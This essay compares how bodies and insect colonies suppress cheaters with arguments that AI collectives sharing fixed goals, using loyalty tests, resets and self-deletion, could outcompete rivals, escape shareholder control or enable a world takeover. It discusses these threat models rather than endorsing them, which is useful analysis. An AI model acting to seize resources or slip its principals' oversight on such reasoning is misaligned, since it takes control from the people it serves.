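# How organisms and insect colonies suppress cheaters, and whether the same would favour AI collectives that keep their goals

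## Cheaters, relatedness and the formation of larger individuals

A honeybee colony contains one queen, who lays nearly all of its eggs, and thousands of workers, who build, forage and feed the young. Workers do not mate, but they can activate their ovaries and lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. A worker who does this passes on more of her genes than she would by rearing the queen's sons, but the colony loses some of her labour. Biologists call her a cheater, meaning a member of a cooperating group that gains reproduction or resources at the group's expense. How do bodies, insect colonies and genomes, whose parts could all gain by cheating, suppress it? And would the same logic favour collectives of AI agents whose members keep the same goals over collectives that let those goals change?

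Ratnieks and Wenseleers, in *Altruism in insect societies and beyond*, estimate that fewer than one in a thousand honeybee workers lay eggs in a colony with a queen. *Drones Do Not Drift between Nests in a Wild Population* reports that workers' sons make up less than 1% of the male brood in the Asian honeybee, because other workers usually find and eat the eggs.

Calling an organism a "cheater" does not imply that it intends to cheat, though some biologists dislike the word because it suggests a scheming mind. Ghoul, Griffin and West, in *Toward an evolutionary definition of cheating*, defend it as a description of an organism that behaves as if it were maximising its own fitness, and they distinguish cheats that deceive their partners from cheats that do not. For example, a bacterium that stops making a useful secretion and lives off what its neighbours secrete does not deceive them. Biologists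 also differ on whether to apply the word to cancer cells. Howe, Rink and colleagues (2022), in *Multicellularity in animals*, set cancer cells apart from egg-laying workers, because a tumour normally dies with its host and so cannot evolve better ways to cheat over many generations. By the definition above, a cancer cell is still a cheater because it takes resources at the body's expense.

### Major evolutionary transitions

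Cheating matters so much to biologists because larger living things formed from parts that had long reproduced for themselves. Replicating molecules joined into genomes. One microbe engulfed another, and the pair became the complex cell, the kind with a nucleus that makes up animals, plants and fungi. Cells joined into bodies, and some insects joined into colonies. In 1995, John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry described these as major evolutionary transitions, in which units that once reproduced independently join into a new individual that reproduces as a whole.

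*Major evolutionary transitions in individuality* (West, Fisher and colleagues, 2015) sets two conditions for a major transition, in which a cooperative group becomes a larger individual. The parts must depend on one another, so that they can replicate only within the group, and conflict among them must be slight enough that the group can count as one organism. Honeybees, leaf-cutter ants and the higher termites meet both conditions. Social aphids have little conflict, but their queens can still breed if the soldiers disappear. In the stingless bee genus *Melipona*, the castes depend on each other, but far more larvae develop into queens than a colony can use. Human societies meet neither condition, so cooperation on a very large scale does not require a major transition.

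The biologist David Queller divided the transitions into two kinds, according to whether the partners are related. Fraternal transitions join relatives, as when cells form a body or insects form a colony. Egalitarian transitions join unrelated partners, as when different genes came to share a genome, or when the ancestor of the cell nucleus took in the ancestor of the mitochondria (the structures that supply the cell with energy).

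| What joined | The larger individual | Kind of transition | A cheater within it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genes | Genome | Egalitarian | A transposable element, a stretch of DNA that inserts extra copies of itself |
| Two unrelated microbes | Complex cell | Egalitarian | A mitochondrial gene that makes a plant male-sterile |
| Cells | Body | Fraternal | A cancer cell |
| Insects | Colony | Fraternal | A worker that lays her own eggs |

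When relatives form a larger individual, they start out alike, so their first gain usually comes from numbers (a clump of cells is harder to eat than one cell), and specialised roles evolve later. Unrelated partners can bring different abilities from the start. Relatives can also go further in self-sacrifice. A skin cell can give up reproduction because the body's egg or sperm cells carry the same genes. A mitochondrion cannot leave reproduction to the nucleus in this way, because the nucleus would not pass on the mitochondrion's own genes.

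Unrelated partners can still share a fate. If a microbe living inside a host passes only to that host's offspring, then whatever helps the host reproduce also helps the microbe. Ågren, Davies and Foster (2019), in *Enforcement is central to the evolution of cooperation*, think this effect is weaker than people assume. The genes in one genome share a fate if any partners do, yet transposable elements make up about half of human DNA. This is mainly because sex mixes genomes every generation, so an element can spread into new lineages even while it harms each body that carries it. The mitochondrial gene in the table has a different way to gain at its host's expense. Plants generally inherit mitochondria through the mother, so a mitochondrial gene loses nothing when its host stops making pollen.

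### Hamilton's rule

Why would selection ever favour giving up one's own reproduction? W. D. Hamilton answered this in 1964 with an inequality:

rB > C

C is the number of offspring the actor forgoes by helping, and B is the number of extra offspring the recipient has as a result. Relatedness, r, measures how much more likely than chance the two are to share a gene. It is 1 for clones and 0 for strangers. A gene that causes helping loses copies through the actor but gains copies through the recipient only to the extent that the recipient also carries it, so B is multiplied by r.

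The rule can also be derived from a simple game, which Birch (2012) uses to introduce it in *Collective Action in the Fraternal Transitions*. Two individuals each choose whether to help the other. Helping lowers the helper's payoff by c and raises the partner's by b. Whatever the partner does, a player who doesn't help is better off by c, so selection on individual payoffs alone removes helping. Suppose each player's score is instead their own payoff plus r times their partner's. Against a partner who helps, helping scores (b − c)(1 + r) and not helping scores b − rc. Against a partner who doesn't help, the scores are rb − c and 0. In both cases the advantage of helping is rb − c, so helping spreads when rb exceeds c.

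A young female insect can either stay and help her mother rear siblings or leave and rear her own offspring. *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* (Bourke, 2023) applies Hamilton's rule to this choice. Selection favours staying when the number of siblings gained, multiplied by her relatedness to siblings, exceeds the number of offspring lost, multiplied by her relatedness to offspring. If her mother mated with one male for life, both relatednesses are 0.5. (In bees, ants and wasps, the figure for siblings is the average of 0.75 for sisters and 0.25 for brothers.) She then breaks even at one sibling per offspring, so selection favours helping even if it is only slightly more efficient than rearing her own young. Consistent with this, colonies with physically distinct worker castes originated in species with a single, once-mated founding female.

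A modern honeybee queen mates with about ten males, which lowers relatedness among her workers to about 0.3. Workers are related to their brothers by 0.25, so their average relatedness to siblings is 0.275, and a helper would have to rear about 1.8 siblings to make up for each offspring she gave up. Yet honeybee workers show some of the most extreme reproductive restraint of any insects. Ratnieks and Wenseleers conclude that relatedness this low cannot account for that restraint, and that much of it must result from workers destroying each other's eggs.

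A single changed gene can produce a cheater among nearly identical cells, which complicates any argument that relies on similarity. The r in Hamilton's rule refers to relatedness at the gene that influences the behaviour, so a genome-wide average can mislead. When a mutation arises in one cell of an otherwise identical group, relatedness at that gene is zero, however alike the cells are elsewhere in the genome. Howe and colleagues give the example of *Pseudomonas* bacteria in chronic lung infections. The cells secrete a substance that gathers iron, which all of them can then absorb. Mutants that stop secreting the substance spread quickly because they take up the iron without helping to gather it.

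### Selection within groups and between groups

Biologists also describe the same process in terms of groups. Within-group selection favours cheaters, who benefit from what cooperators provide without contributing themselves. Between-group selection favours cooperation, because groups with more cooperators produce more. George Price's equation adds the two effects together.

The general form of Price's equation splits any change in a trait's average into two parts (Gardner 2020, *Price's equation made clear*). Selection is the extent to which individuals with more of the trait leave more offspring. Transmission is the average difference in the trait between parents and their offspring, with more weight on parents that leave more offspring. The equation is a method of accounting that follows from the definitions alone, so it cannot be used by itself to make predictions.

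To apply it to groups, treat each whole group as a parent, as *The Price Equation Program* does. Let p be a group's share of cooperators and w its output relative to the average group. Then:

change in the overall share of cooperators = Cov(w, p) + E(wΔp)

The covariance Cov(w, p) represents selection between groups and is positive when groups with more cooperators grow faster. The other term represents selection within groups and is the average change in p inside each group, weighted by the group's output.

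Suppose there are two groups of 100, one with 90 cooperators and the other with 10. If p is the fraction of cooperators in a group, a cheater in that group leaves 10 + 5p offspring and a cooperator leaves 9 + 5p. Cooperators leave one fewer offspring because they cooperate, while everyone in the group, including cheaters, receives the benefit of 5p.

| | First group | Second group | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
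| Cooperators at the start | 90 of 100 (90%) | 10 of 100 (10%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| Offspring per cooperator | 13.5 | 9.5 | 13.1 on average |
| Offspring per cheater | 14.5 | 10.5 | 10.9 on average |
| Cooperators among the offspring | 1,215 of 1,360 (89.3%) | 95 of 1,040 (9.1%) | 1,310 of 2,400 (54.6%) |

Cheaters do better than cooperators in both groups, so the share of cooperators falls in each. Their share of the whole population still rises, from 50% to 54.6%, because the first group produces more offspring and most of them are cooperators. In Price's terms, selection between groups adds about 5.3 percentage points and selection within groups subtracts about 0.75.

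Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. *Coexistence and cooperation in structured habitats* describes it in microbial strains that grow in separate patches and then mix, and notes that researchers have studied it in engineered microbes.

Hamilton's rule gives the same answer. The average cooperator lives in a group that is 82% cooperators, and the average cheater in one that is 18% cooperators. The difference, 0.64, is relatedness (r) in the statistical sense. Each cooperator adds 0.05 offspring to each of 100 group members, itself included, so the benefit (B) is 5. The cost (C) is 1. Then rB is 3.2, which is greater than C.

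The example favoured cooperators, though. With 50 of them in each group, r would be zero, and their share would fall from 50% to 47.9% in one generation. They would break even if split roughly 72 to 28 between the groups. Cooperation can therefore persist among equally exposed cheaters only if groups differ enough in their share of cooperators, a condition that *Acknowledging selection at sub-organismal levels resolves controversy on pro-cooperation mechanisms* also states. These differences must also be renewed. If the two groups kept growing side by side for many generations, the first would come to make up nearly the whole population. Selection would then have almost no difference between groups to act on, while cheaters kept gaining within the first group.

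For decades biologists argued over whether kin selection (helping relatives) or group selection explained altruism. Gardner thinks Price's equation largely settled the matter, because both accounts divide up the same total effect of selection. According to *Kin and multilevel selection in social evolution*, most biologists accept that the two are equivalent, although the number who disagree has grown.

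The narrower objection that the arithmetic alone does not identify causes seems right. *Beyond formal equivalence* points out that groups can differ in output merely because their members differ as individuals. If "cooperators" helped nobody and were just more fertile wherever they lived, the group with more of them would still outgrow the other, and the equation would still have a between-group component. In the example above, this component does reflect an effect of the group, because an individual of either type leaves more offspring when its neighbours cooperate.

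### Copying, interests and enforcement

Accurate copying, aligned interests and enforcement can all go with low levels of cheating, and it is easy to take one for another.

Accurate copying means that offspring resemble their parents. In the two-group example copying was perfect, so every offspring was the same type as its parent. Cheaters still increased their share within each group, because accurate copying preserves cheaters as well as cooperators. It helps cooperation by preventing new cheaters from appearing. If 2% of the cooperators' offspring became cheaters, the overall share of cooperators would reach 53.5% instead of 54.6%. At an error rate of about 8.4%, the gain would disappear.

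Members have aligned interests when selection favours the same outcome for all of them. Bourke defines an evolutionary conflict as the opposite case, in which the trait value that would maximise one party's fitness, counting effects on relatives, differs from the value that would maximise another's. By this definition, skin cells and egg cells have no conflict over how the body should trade survival against reproduction, because they carry the same genes. Copying can produce alignment, most obviously when a body starts from a single cell. But the *Pseudomonas* mutants show that being nearly identical genetically does not guarantee it, and a host and a microbe that can reproduce only together have largely aligned interests without recent common ancestry.

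Members of a group can also have conflicting interests that don't affect their behaviour. A honeybee worker would get more copies of her genes into the next generation if she favoured full sisters over half-sisters when rearing new queens. Workers cannot reliably tell the two apart, so this remains what Bourke calls a potential conflict. A group may therefore look harmonious because its members have identical interests or because they cannot act on their differences.

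Enforcement is any evolved action or mechanism that reduces selfish behaviour within a group. It can work even when members' interests conflict, because it reduces what a cheater gains. A honeybee worker would gain from sons that survived, but laying eggs brings her little if other workers eat them. Similarly, legumes give more resources to the root bacteria that supply more nitrogen. West and colleagues expect sanctions like this to sustain cooperation even where the bacteria inside one host are barely related.

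Researchers disagree about how much each of these contributed to the major transitions. West and colleagues argue that the way groups form, which sets relatedness from the start, mattered most, and that active repression of competition played a minor part at many key points. Ågren and colleagues consider enforcement often critical. They say that a focus on family groups has obscured how widely it operates, because kin selection cannot explain alliances between non-relatives. Bourke argues that it depends on the case. The first multicellular bodies were small clones with too few cell divisions for harmful mutations to matter, so there was no conflict to resolve. The first insect colonies were families in which conflict could arise, because a daughter could gain by replacing the queen.

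These positions conflict less than they seem to, because a group can begin with aligned interests and need enforcement later, once it has grown larger or, as in honeybees, once its queens mate with more males.

### Interests and goals

A cell has "interests" only in the sense that selection favours some outcomes over others. It has an interest in dividing if, other things equal, variants that divide more leave more descendants. The cell does not represent that outcome or aim at it. Even this limited sense is harder to apply in a highly integrated body. Birch asks whether cells and workers still qualify as evolutionary agents when they cannot survive alone and have lost much of their ancestors' ability to act independently.

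An AI agent is a program that chooses and carries out actions towards some objective. It may have goals, which are outcomes that guide what it does. Goals can easily differ from interests in the biologist's sense. A worker bee's interests depend on how many males her mother mated with, so they would change with that number even if the worker stayed the same. A goal belongs to the agent that acts on it and need not concern reproduction. Selection can still act on AI agents. If a company makes more copies of the agents that please its customers, selection favours pleasing customers, whatever goals those agents have. Such agents have both interests and goals, and the two may conflict.

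A collective is a group of agents that work together. Goal fidelity is how accurately its members, and the agents that later replace them, keep the collective's goals. Goal drift is a change in these agents' goals that the collective did not choose, so a deliberate revision is not drift, however large it is.

Goal fidelity is more like accurate copying than like aligned interests. Two copies of the same AI model have opposed goals if they negotiate with each other, one to buy at a low price and the other to sell at a high one, whereas quite different models share a goal if they both work to keep the same power grid running.

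Agents can remain rivals even if their goals are copied perfectly. If every agent in a collective aims to enlarge its own budget, and every successor inherits that goal exactly, the members will compete for money indefinitely. Clones avoid this problem because they share the same genes, and a gene's success under selection depends on its total number of copies, whichever cells carry them. For AI agents to be aligned in the same way, their goals would have to refer to the same outcome, which "enlarge my own budget" does not, because "my" refers to a different agent each time.

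## The view that collectives with shared, stable goals will win

Several writers on AI think that collectives whose members share a stable goal will displace collectives whose members do not. Carl Shulman argued this in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) for emulations, which are programs that would imitate a particular human brain closely enough to do that person's work. Nobody has built one yet, but much of the argument would apply to any software that could replace human workers. Shulman extended it to such software in an Oxford seminar the same year, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, and compared these collectives to insect colonies and multicellular bodies.

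### Shulman's superorganisms

Shulman calls a group of related emulations a superorganism if each member is ready to sacrifice itself for their shared aims. A member would usually do this by being deleted after finishing its task, and its computer would then go to another copy.

An emulation of a person might agree to this for several reasons. Some people believe that psychological continuity is what matters in survival, so deleting a copy made last night would be no worse than forgetting an evening. In a 2009 survey of philosophers that Shulman cites, more than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an exact duplicate elsewhere, and slightly fewer thought the person dies. Others might regard deletion as death and accept it anyway, as a soldier might accept death for a country.

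Even a selfish emulation could found a superorganism. Suppose it cares only about its own future copies and is about to split into two. It cares about both equally, so it does best if each cares about the other as much as about itself. It therefore has a reason to train that concern into itself before it splits, so that the two copies will want the same outcome.

A group whose members accept deletion can get more work out of the same computers. People's output varies with tiredness, distraction and boredom, and they produce nothing while asleep. A superorganism could save an emulation's state at regular intervals, find the state in which it works best, and start a copy from it for each short job. For a longer job, a copy would first learn what the job requires, and the group would then start further copies from that copy's saved state. Shulman thinks this might increase output severalfold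 on tasks that take less than about an hour.

He describes this as a one-time gain, and expects more from cumulative improvement. A superorganism could teach a subject to thousands or millions of copies by different methods, test them all, keep the best as the template for the next generation and delete the rest. It could also alter the emulation software to mimic the effects of drugs, surgery or genetic changes. Most of these alterations would leave a copy impaired or mentally ill, so the method depends on being free to delete the failures. Because each round starts from the best result of the last, small gains add up. If one group triples its output once and then stops, a group that improves by 10% a round will overtake it in the twelfth round. Some discoveries would work only on the mind the group had experimented on, so rivals could not use them.

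The same methods could produce trustworthy members. Every copy starts with the motives and loyalties of the saved state it came from. A superorganism could give copies psychological tests, stage situations that tempt them to disloyalty, and inspect their software directly. Experience might later change a copy's values, so members would agree to be deleted after a limited time and replaced by fresh copies of the checked state. This reset prevents goal drift from building up, and nobody has to detect the drift or know how to correct it.

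Any number of copies could then act together without courts or contracts. Shulman's example is a business that develops better emulations. If an improved emulation copied itself freely, competition among the copies would push their wages down to the cost of running them, and the business would recover little of what it had spent on research. Patents and copyright could help, but the incentive to pirate a worker would be far greater than for any program today. The members of a superorganism would limit their own copying because they all want the group to profit. Like honeybee workers, they would refrain from reproducing, but other members would not have to police them.

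The last step is competition. As long as an emulation earns more than its computer costs to rent, someone can profit by running another copy. As copies multiply, wages fall and rents rise until they are equal. Suppose both settle at $1 an hour, and a new lineage appears that does 5% more work in the same time. Each copy earns $1.05 an hour, so its owners can keep adding copies until the rent reaches $1.04, when every other emulation runs at a loss. Shulman concludes that superorganisms could in this way become most of the emulation population in an unregulated market.

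A government could forbid the practices that give superorganisms their advantage. Shulman doubts that such a ban would last, because an economy run by emulations might double in size every few weeks, and a country that allowed superorganisms could soon have a much larger economy than one that did not. The country with superorganisms might also be more willing to fight. He imagines two powers, each able to destroy the other with a first strike but certain to lose 90% of its own population to retaliation. People who value their own lives would face a 90% chance of death, while a superorganism would lose copies that it could replace after rebuilding the hardware. He makes an exception for a world authority strong enough to control the competition.

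### Disloyalty as a limit on size

Other writers start from what limits the growth of human organisations. One limit is the principal-agent problem, in which one party (the principal) relies on another (the agent) who has different aims and whom the principal cannot fully monitor. Large groups also suffer from free riding. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, draws on Mancur Olson's 1965 account of why large groups of self-interested people often fail to achieve something that would benefit them all. Each person's contribution makes almost no difference, so each leaves the effort to others.

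A simple example shows the effect of group size. Suppose a member loses c by contributing, and the contribution produces a total benefit b that all n members share equally. A self-interested member gets back b/n, so it contributes only if b/n is greater than c. If b is ten times c, it contributes in a group of nine but not in a group of eleven. Now suppose every member wants the group's total to be as large as possible. Each then contributes whenever b is greater than c, regardless of n. In terms of Hamilton's rule, these members treat one another as if r were 1.

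Sotala concludes that copies with the same goal system could cooperate without losing anything to defection or spending resources on enforcement. That overstates their advantage if Shulman's scheme is the way to get such copies, since his superorganisms have to spend resources on loyalty tests and resets.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom took up Shulman's argument in a 2014 book on superintelligence. He treats the difficulty of keeping members in line as offsetting the benefits of size. If designers could choose the members' motives, that difficulty would shrink, and firms and states could become larger. A superorganism's advantage would depend partly on the law. If the law forbids deleting emulations against their will, employers of self-concerned emulations must keep paying to run workers they no longer need, while a superorganism's redundant members delete themselves. If the law allows it,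 the advantage is smaller, though devoted members would still need less supervision and waste less effort on office politics.

Bostrom also argues that if the only way to get such devotion is to copy one mind, the group will have a narrower range of abilities than its rivals. It could give the copies different skills by training some as accountants and others as engineers, but they would all have the same talents.

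In his view, though, a superorganism is a group whose members are all committed to the same goal, whether or not they are copies. Creating one takes only part of what AI alignment would require, because designers who cannot give an AI exactly the goal they intend might still be able to give a million AIs the same goal. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, add that the goal must be non-indexical, meaning that it does not refer to the agent that holds it. This rules out goals such as "enlarge my own budget".

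In *What fully automated firms will look like*, an essay developed with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, Dwarkesh Patel (2025) imagines Google replacing its 30,000 middle managers with AI copies of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The copies could review every product and every piece of code according to one strategy, and no manager would pursue a separate agenda. Patel combines this with Ronald Coase's theory that companies exist because organising work internally can cost less than arranging it on the market. If copies of one mind can coordinate more cheaply than human employees, firms should grow.

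Patel also explains why successful organisations might spread. He quotes the writer Gwern Branwen, who asks why the best companies have not copied themselves and taken over every market. Branwen answers that companies consist of people, who can't be copied, so a company cannot reliably reproduce its culture even in its own later years. An AI firm could copy an entire team that had worked well. In terms of Price's equation, selection among companies has little lasting effect if their successors don't resemble them, and copying would make the resemblance much closer. This strengthens the case considerably, because a collective that succeeds through its members' loyalty could found others with the same advantage.

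Patel puts his confidence in the essay's argument at 25%, and he identifies two limits. A firm learns from its profits and losses whether its plans are working, and one that grew too large could lose touch with that outside check. The principal-agent problem would also get worse at the top, because the AI managers would know everything about the business while the shareholders would know as little as they do now. Even if the copies managing the firm were perfectly loyal to one another, they might not serve the shareholders.

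### Millidge on large minds

In a talk in December 2025, published the following month, the AI researcher Beren Millidge applied the same reasoning to empires. He thinks the difficulty of coordination kept any ancient empire from taking over the world, even though conquered land supplied the resources for more conquest. A pharaoh had to send a general, who might use the army to seize the throne, and appoint officials, who might keep the taxes. An AI could send a copy of itself instead, and the two could stay in constant contact by exchanging their internal states directly.

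Millidge compares the way AI minds might join together to the origin of multicellular life. When cells joined into bodies, organisms became many orders of magnitude larger, and their cells could specialise, whereas a bacterium has to do everything for itself. AI minds might similarly form a much larger mind with highly specialised members. It would be vulnerable to something like cancer, in which a member starts copying itself for its own benefit. Alignment, the work of giving AI systems the intended goals and ensuring they keep them, would be its defence. Millidge offers this as an analogy and does not say how the defence would work.

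Distance makes the problem harder, because no signal travels faster than light. A single mind occupying a structure built around a star would be several light-minutes across, so any thought that involved the whole mind would take minutes. The nearest star system beyond the Sun is about four light-years away, so sending a question there and receiving the answer would take more than eight years. A mind that wanted to expand that far would have to send a successor able to decide for itself. If it expected the successor's goals to drift too much, it would have no reason to send one. Millidge infers that a mind's ability to align its successors limits how far it can spread.

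The limit could be quite sensitive to small errors. Suppose each successor creates the next, and the goals have a 99% chance of surviving each handover. The chance that they survive a hundred handovers is then only about 37%. If the chance per handover is 99.9%, the chance of surviving all hundred rises to about 90%.

Millidge is less sure than Shulman that unity would last. Minds might combine for some purposes and later separate, like slime mould cells, which gather to reproduce and then disperse. He also describes a way to reach shared goals without copying. If a large mind grows by persuading others to join, it has to offer goals they can accept, so its goals would come partly from its members.

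### The argument in numbered premises

A goal-preserving collective uses resources to keep its members' and successors' goals fixed. A drift-tolerant collective accepts goal drift and saves those resources. Together, these writers' claims support the following argument for goal-preserving collectives, although none of the writers states it in exactly this form.

1. **Biological.** Major evolutionary transitions have repeatedly produced larger individuals that can do things their parts could not do alone. They happened where conflict among the parts was slight or where something suppressed it.
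2. **Economic.** Disloyalty, and the expense of guarding against it, keeps firms, armies and states smaller and less effective than they would otherwise be.
3. **About AI.** Designers, or AI systems themselves, can create many agents that all aim at the same outcome.
4. **About AI.** A collective can keep its members' and successors' goals fixed for less than it gains from their loyalty.
5. **About AI.** A collective whose members accept deletion can run them at their most productive and improve them quickly by experiment.
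6. **Economic.** Competition is intense enough for a modest advantage to displace rivals, and no authority prevents this.

*Conclusion:* goal-preserving collectives will come to control most of the resources for which AI collectives compete.

If the five claims about economics and AI are true, the conclusion follows without the biological premise. Biology provides evidence that large-scale cooperation is possible, at least for cells, since a human body keeps trillions of them cooperating for decades. Biologists can also study how bodies achieve this and what trade-offs it involves.

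The argument depends most on premise 4, that the benefits of keeping goals fixed outweigh the drawbacks, and none of these writers estimates either. Resetting a copy erases its experience along with any drift, which is a loss unless that experience has no value once the job is done. The collective can instead save the experienced copy as a new starting state, but it must then check again that the copy is loyal.

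Quick improvement by experiment (premise 5) makes it harder to keep goals fixed, because an alteration that makes a mind more productive may also change what it wants. Shulman himself expects fierce competition to push groups into such alterations. The one-time gain from working at peak also looks less decisive for AI than for emulations. Today's language models do not get tired, and anyone who runs one can start each job from the same saved model, so collectives that let their goals drift have this advantage too.

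The economic premises can also be disputed. The economist Robin Hanson replies in *Shulman On Superorgs*, on Overcoming Bias, that property rights, contracts and trade could secure most of the same gains cheaply. A 5% edge drives out every rival only if the workers are interchangeable and all bid for the same computers. Patel expects AI firms to rely on data and industry knowledge that their competitors cannot get, which could keep a slightly less efficient firm in business for a long time.

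### Unity in the service of good and bad goals

The argument applies whether the shared goal is good or bad. Shulman points out that a government could staff its army, bureaucracy and police with billions of copies of one loyal mind, perhaps with one copy watching each of the other residents. It could use them to prevent the development of weapons of mass destruction, to uphold a democratic constitution, or to make a totalitarian state permanent.

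Human conspirators have reason to fear that their allies will turn on them. Bostrom describes a group of a hundred people in which sixty could seize power and exclude the rest. Thirty-five of the sixty could then do the same to the other twenty-five, and so on, which gives everyone a reason to respect the existing rules. He notes that a single unified AI would not have this problem. Copies of an AI that all wanted the same outcome would also have little reason to fear one another.

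Shulman also thinks superorganisms could make treaties easier to enforce. Two states that distrust each other could send out joint inspection teams of copies from both sides. The teams' messages would be short and public, so no inspector could pass secrets in code. Regular resets would erase what the inspectors had seen, so each state could let them in without giving away its military plans. Overall, he expects superorganisms to increase the risk that a group with objectionable values takes over the world, but to reduce the risk that unrestrained competition destroys human values. He suggests selecting and testing the earliest emulations for benevolence, since later ones might inherit their values.

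Bostrom and Shulman add that institutions could become stable enough to protect people from war and expropriation during very rapid change. But despots could also become harder to overthrow and have less need to satisfy anyone else. A government that could reliably prevent revolt might find it easier to go to war. Better coordination within companies could also help them form cartels and resist regulation, so cooperation at one level can damage cooperation at the level above. Criminal law would need to change, because the threat of punishment does little to deter an agent that is willing to be deleted. They suggest that penalties might have to fall on the group's goals or on whoever created its members.

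## The view that rules and trade can replace shared goals

Robin Hanson thinks that agents with very different goals can work together on a large scale if they live under laws that all of them accept. In *Prefer Law to Values*, a 2009 post on Overcoming Bias that predates Shulman's paper, he asks readers to imagine that they must leave their country and choose another. Most would look for demand for their skills, low prices and little theft or violence, and few would choose by how a country's people answer surveys about their values. Hanson would judge future robots in the same way, and he thinks it matters little what they want if they get it mainly through trade.

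Hanson's 2011 reply to Shulman on Overcoming Bias applies this view to emulations. Shulman's superorganisms gain much of their advantage from members who accept deletion, and Hanson proposes getting the same result by contract. Before a copy is made, an emulation can agree that the copy will start with certain resources and end when it can no longer pay for its computer. Farmers long lived under a similar condition, since those who couldn't get enough food from their land starved. Competition would still favour emulations that accept such terms peacefully, but Hanson thinks this is much less demanding than devotion to a group.

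He makes a similar argument about theft. Copies with the same values might not steal from one another, but they would still need protection from copies of other people, who might rob or enslave them. Once a legal system exists to provide that protection, applying it among copies of one person takes little extra effort. Shared goals then benefit the copies only through what they add to that system.

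Contracts might even replace some goal preservation. The philosopher David Chalmers described an ideal in which people could prove that AI systems, and any systems those create, would always keep certain benign values. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson prefers contracts in which older generations pay younger ones to preserve specific loyalties. He considers such contracts easier and safer, and says they have many successful precedents.

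A small economy of this kind already exists among AI agents. The Kempner Institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds* describes a system in which agents bid virtual money for the right to carry out each stage of a task. Agents that help complete the task earn money and get more chances to act, while those that repeatedly fail to help lose money and may have to leave. These rules led the agents to specialise and divide the labour. However, the rules reward only work on the assigned task, so the result is weak evidence about agents whose owners want different things.

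### What shared goals add once rules exist

Hanson accepts that coordination can bring huge gains, especially in war, but he doubts that it requires shared values. He notes that even agents with identical values can coordinate badly. He gives no example, but suppose a flood cuts off two villages, one with 100 people and one with 60, and each of two rescue teams has time to reach only one. Both teams want to save as many people as possible, but they cannot talk to each other. If both go to the larger village, they save 100 people instead of 160. Exact copies are especially prone to this mistake because they reason in the same way from the same information. A rule that assigns the teams to different villages prevents it, and teams with different aims could follow the same rule.

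Agents also need to know what is worth doing. Strange Loop Canon's *Homo Agenticus* argues that central planning does not solve this just because the workers are software, since much useful knowledge exists only close to the work. Money helps because a price sums up many separate negotiations in one signal.

In *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, Millidge argues that AIs could communicate better than people because they could exchange internal states, while people have to compress their thoughts into language. Hitzig (2025) argues that powerful AI can write down local knowledge that used to exist only in workers' heads, and can process far more of it, which makes central control more efficient. Both developments would help a firm whose agents work for pay as well as a superorganism.

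Shared goals also make bargains easier to reach and keep. Guive Assadi, who works at a company that sells training environments to AI developers, defends a view close to Hanson's but notes in *The case for AI property rights* that even fully rational parties face two obstacles to a bargain. They may be unable to reveal private information credibly without losing an advantage, and they cannot always bind their future selves to keep a promise. Agents that want the same outcome largely avoid both obstacles, because they gain nothing by bluffing or by breaking a promise that still serves that outcome. Neither Shulman nor Millidge makes this argument, but it is probably the best reply to the claim that rules are enough.

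Shared goals matter most for help that nobody can specify in a contract. Suppose a copy that runs a firm's payroll notices a possible fault in another department's software. If it cares only about its own pay, it has little reason to spend an hour investigating, and the firm cannot reward it for a suspicion that nobody else knows about. If it wants the whole firm to succeed, it investigates whenever the expected saving is worth more than the hour. Shulman's own example is the piracy of improved emulations, which he thinks the law would struggle to prevent. Hanson is more optimistic. In *The Age of Em* (2016), his book about an economy run by emulations, he expects most of them to fear having their minds stolen but to have many ways of avoiding it.

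### Keeping specialised copies the same

Hanson also thinks Shulman underestimates how hard it is to share goals. As Hanson reads him, Shulman pictures a mind's values as a small file that every part of a large system can use as easily as one part can. But values may be hard to separate from the rest of a mind. When the parts of a large system adapt to different circumstances, their values may change along with their skills, and the differences could be hard to find and remove. For example, a copy that has bargained with suppliers for years may come to want low prices for their own sake. If the same habits make it a good negotiator and a stingy colleague, nobody can remove the stinginess without losing some of the skill. Today's AI looks closer to Hanson's view than to Shulman's. Assadi describes neural networks as opaque even to themselves, and more like brains than like software that engineers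 can formally verify.

Shulman's resets avoid having to locate the values, but Hanson objects that they lose what the copies have learned. Copies that have adapted to different tasks may have skills that nobody can merge into a single mind, and the version that does best on average may be much worse at each task than the best specialist. Suppose a generalist scores 80 on each of three tasks, while each specialist scores 100 on its own task and 60 on the other two, for an average of 73. A group that must choose one version would choose the generalist and score 80 on every task, while a rival that keeps all three specialists would score 100.

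The group could instead keep a saved state for each specialism, as Shulman's method for longer jobs allows, and check each one for loyalty. Neither Shulman nor Millidge estimates how much computing the checks would need, but it should depend mainly on the number of states, because all copies of one state start out identical. Suppose one check uses as much computing as 10,000 hours of work. If a million copies each work for an hour from that state, the check adds 1% to the computing used. If only a hundred copies do, the check uses a hundred times as much computing as the work. Keeping goals shared would therefore take much more computing per hour of work in rare occupations than in those that employ vast numbers of identical workers.

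Hanson's own forecast weakens his objection about learning. In *The Age of Em*, he expects "spurs" to do most of the work. These are copies that start when a workday begins and end or retire by its close. They give up chances to learn from their tasks, but they cut costs by a factor of two or three. If he is right, most work loses little from resets. But someone still has to acquire the experience that spurs start with, and Hanson expects most emulations to have lived through 50 or more subjective years.

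Groups would also lose less in a reset if they could recover what their specialists had learned. Millidge expects AIs to merge, for instance by combining their weights, the numbers a model learns in training. In the interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (Filan, 2026), Filan mentions research on merging, but Assadi sees no obvious use for it. Written notes may be more practical. If Hitzig is right about local knowledge, specialists could pass most of what they know to fresh copies in writing, and a reset would destroy only what they could not put into words.

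It should also be easier to check digital minds than people. Millidge suggests that AIs might read one another's code and internal states so well that deception becomes essentially impossible. Assadi says that before starting a business with someone, he would like to simulate that person in a thousand situations to see whether they would defraud him. Such methods make it easier to keep goals the same, but also to trust a stranger. In *The Age of Em*, emulations agree to occasional simulations that they cannot distinguish from reality, so they suspect a test in any unusual situation and behave reliably. Shulman proposed staged situations to find loyal copies, but in this example they keep emulations honest whatever their goals.

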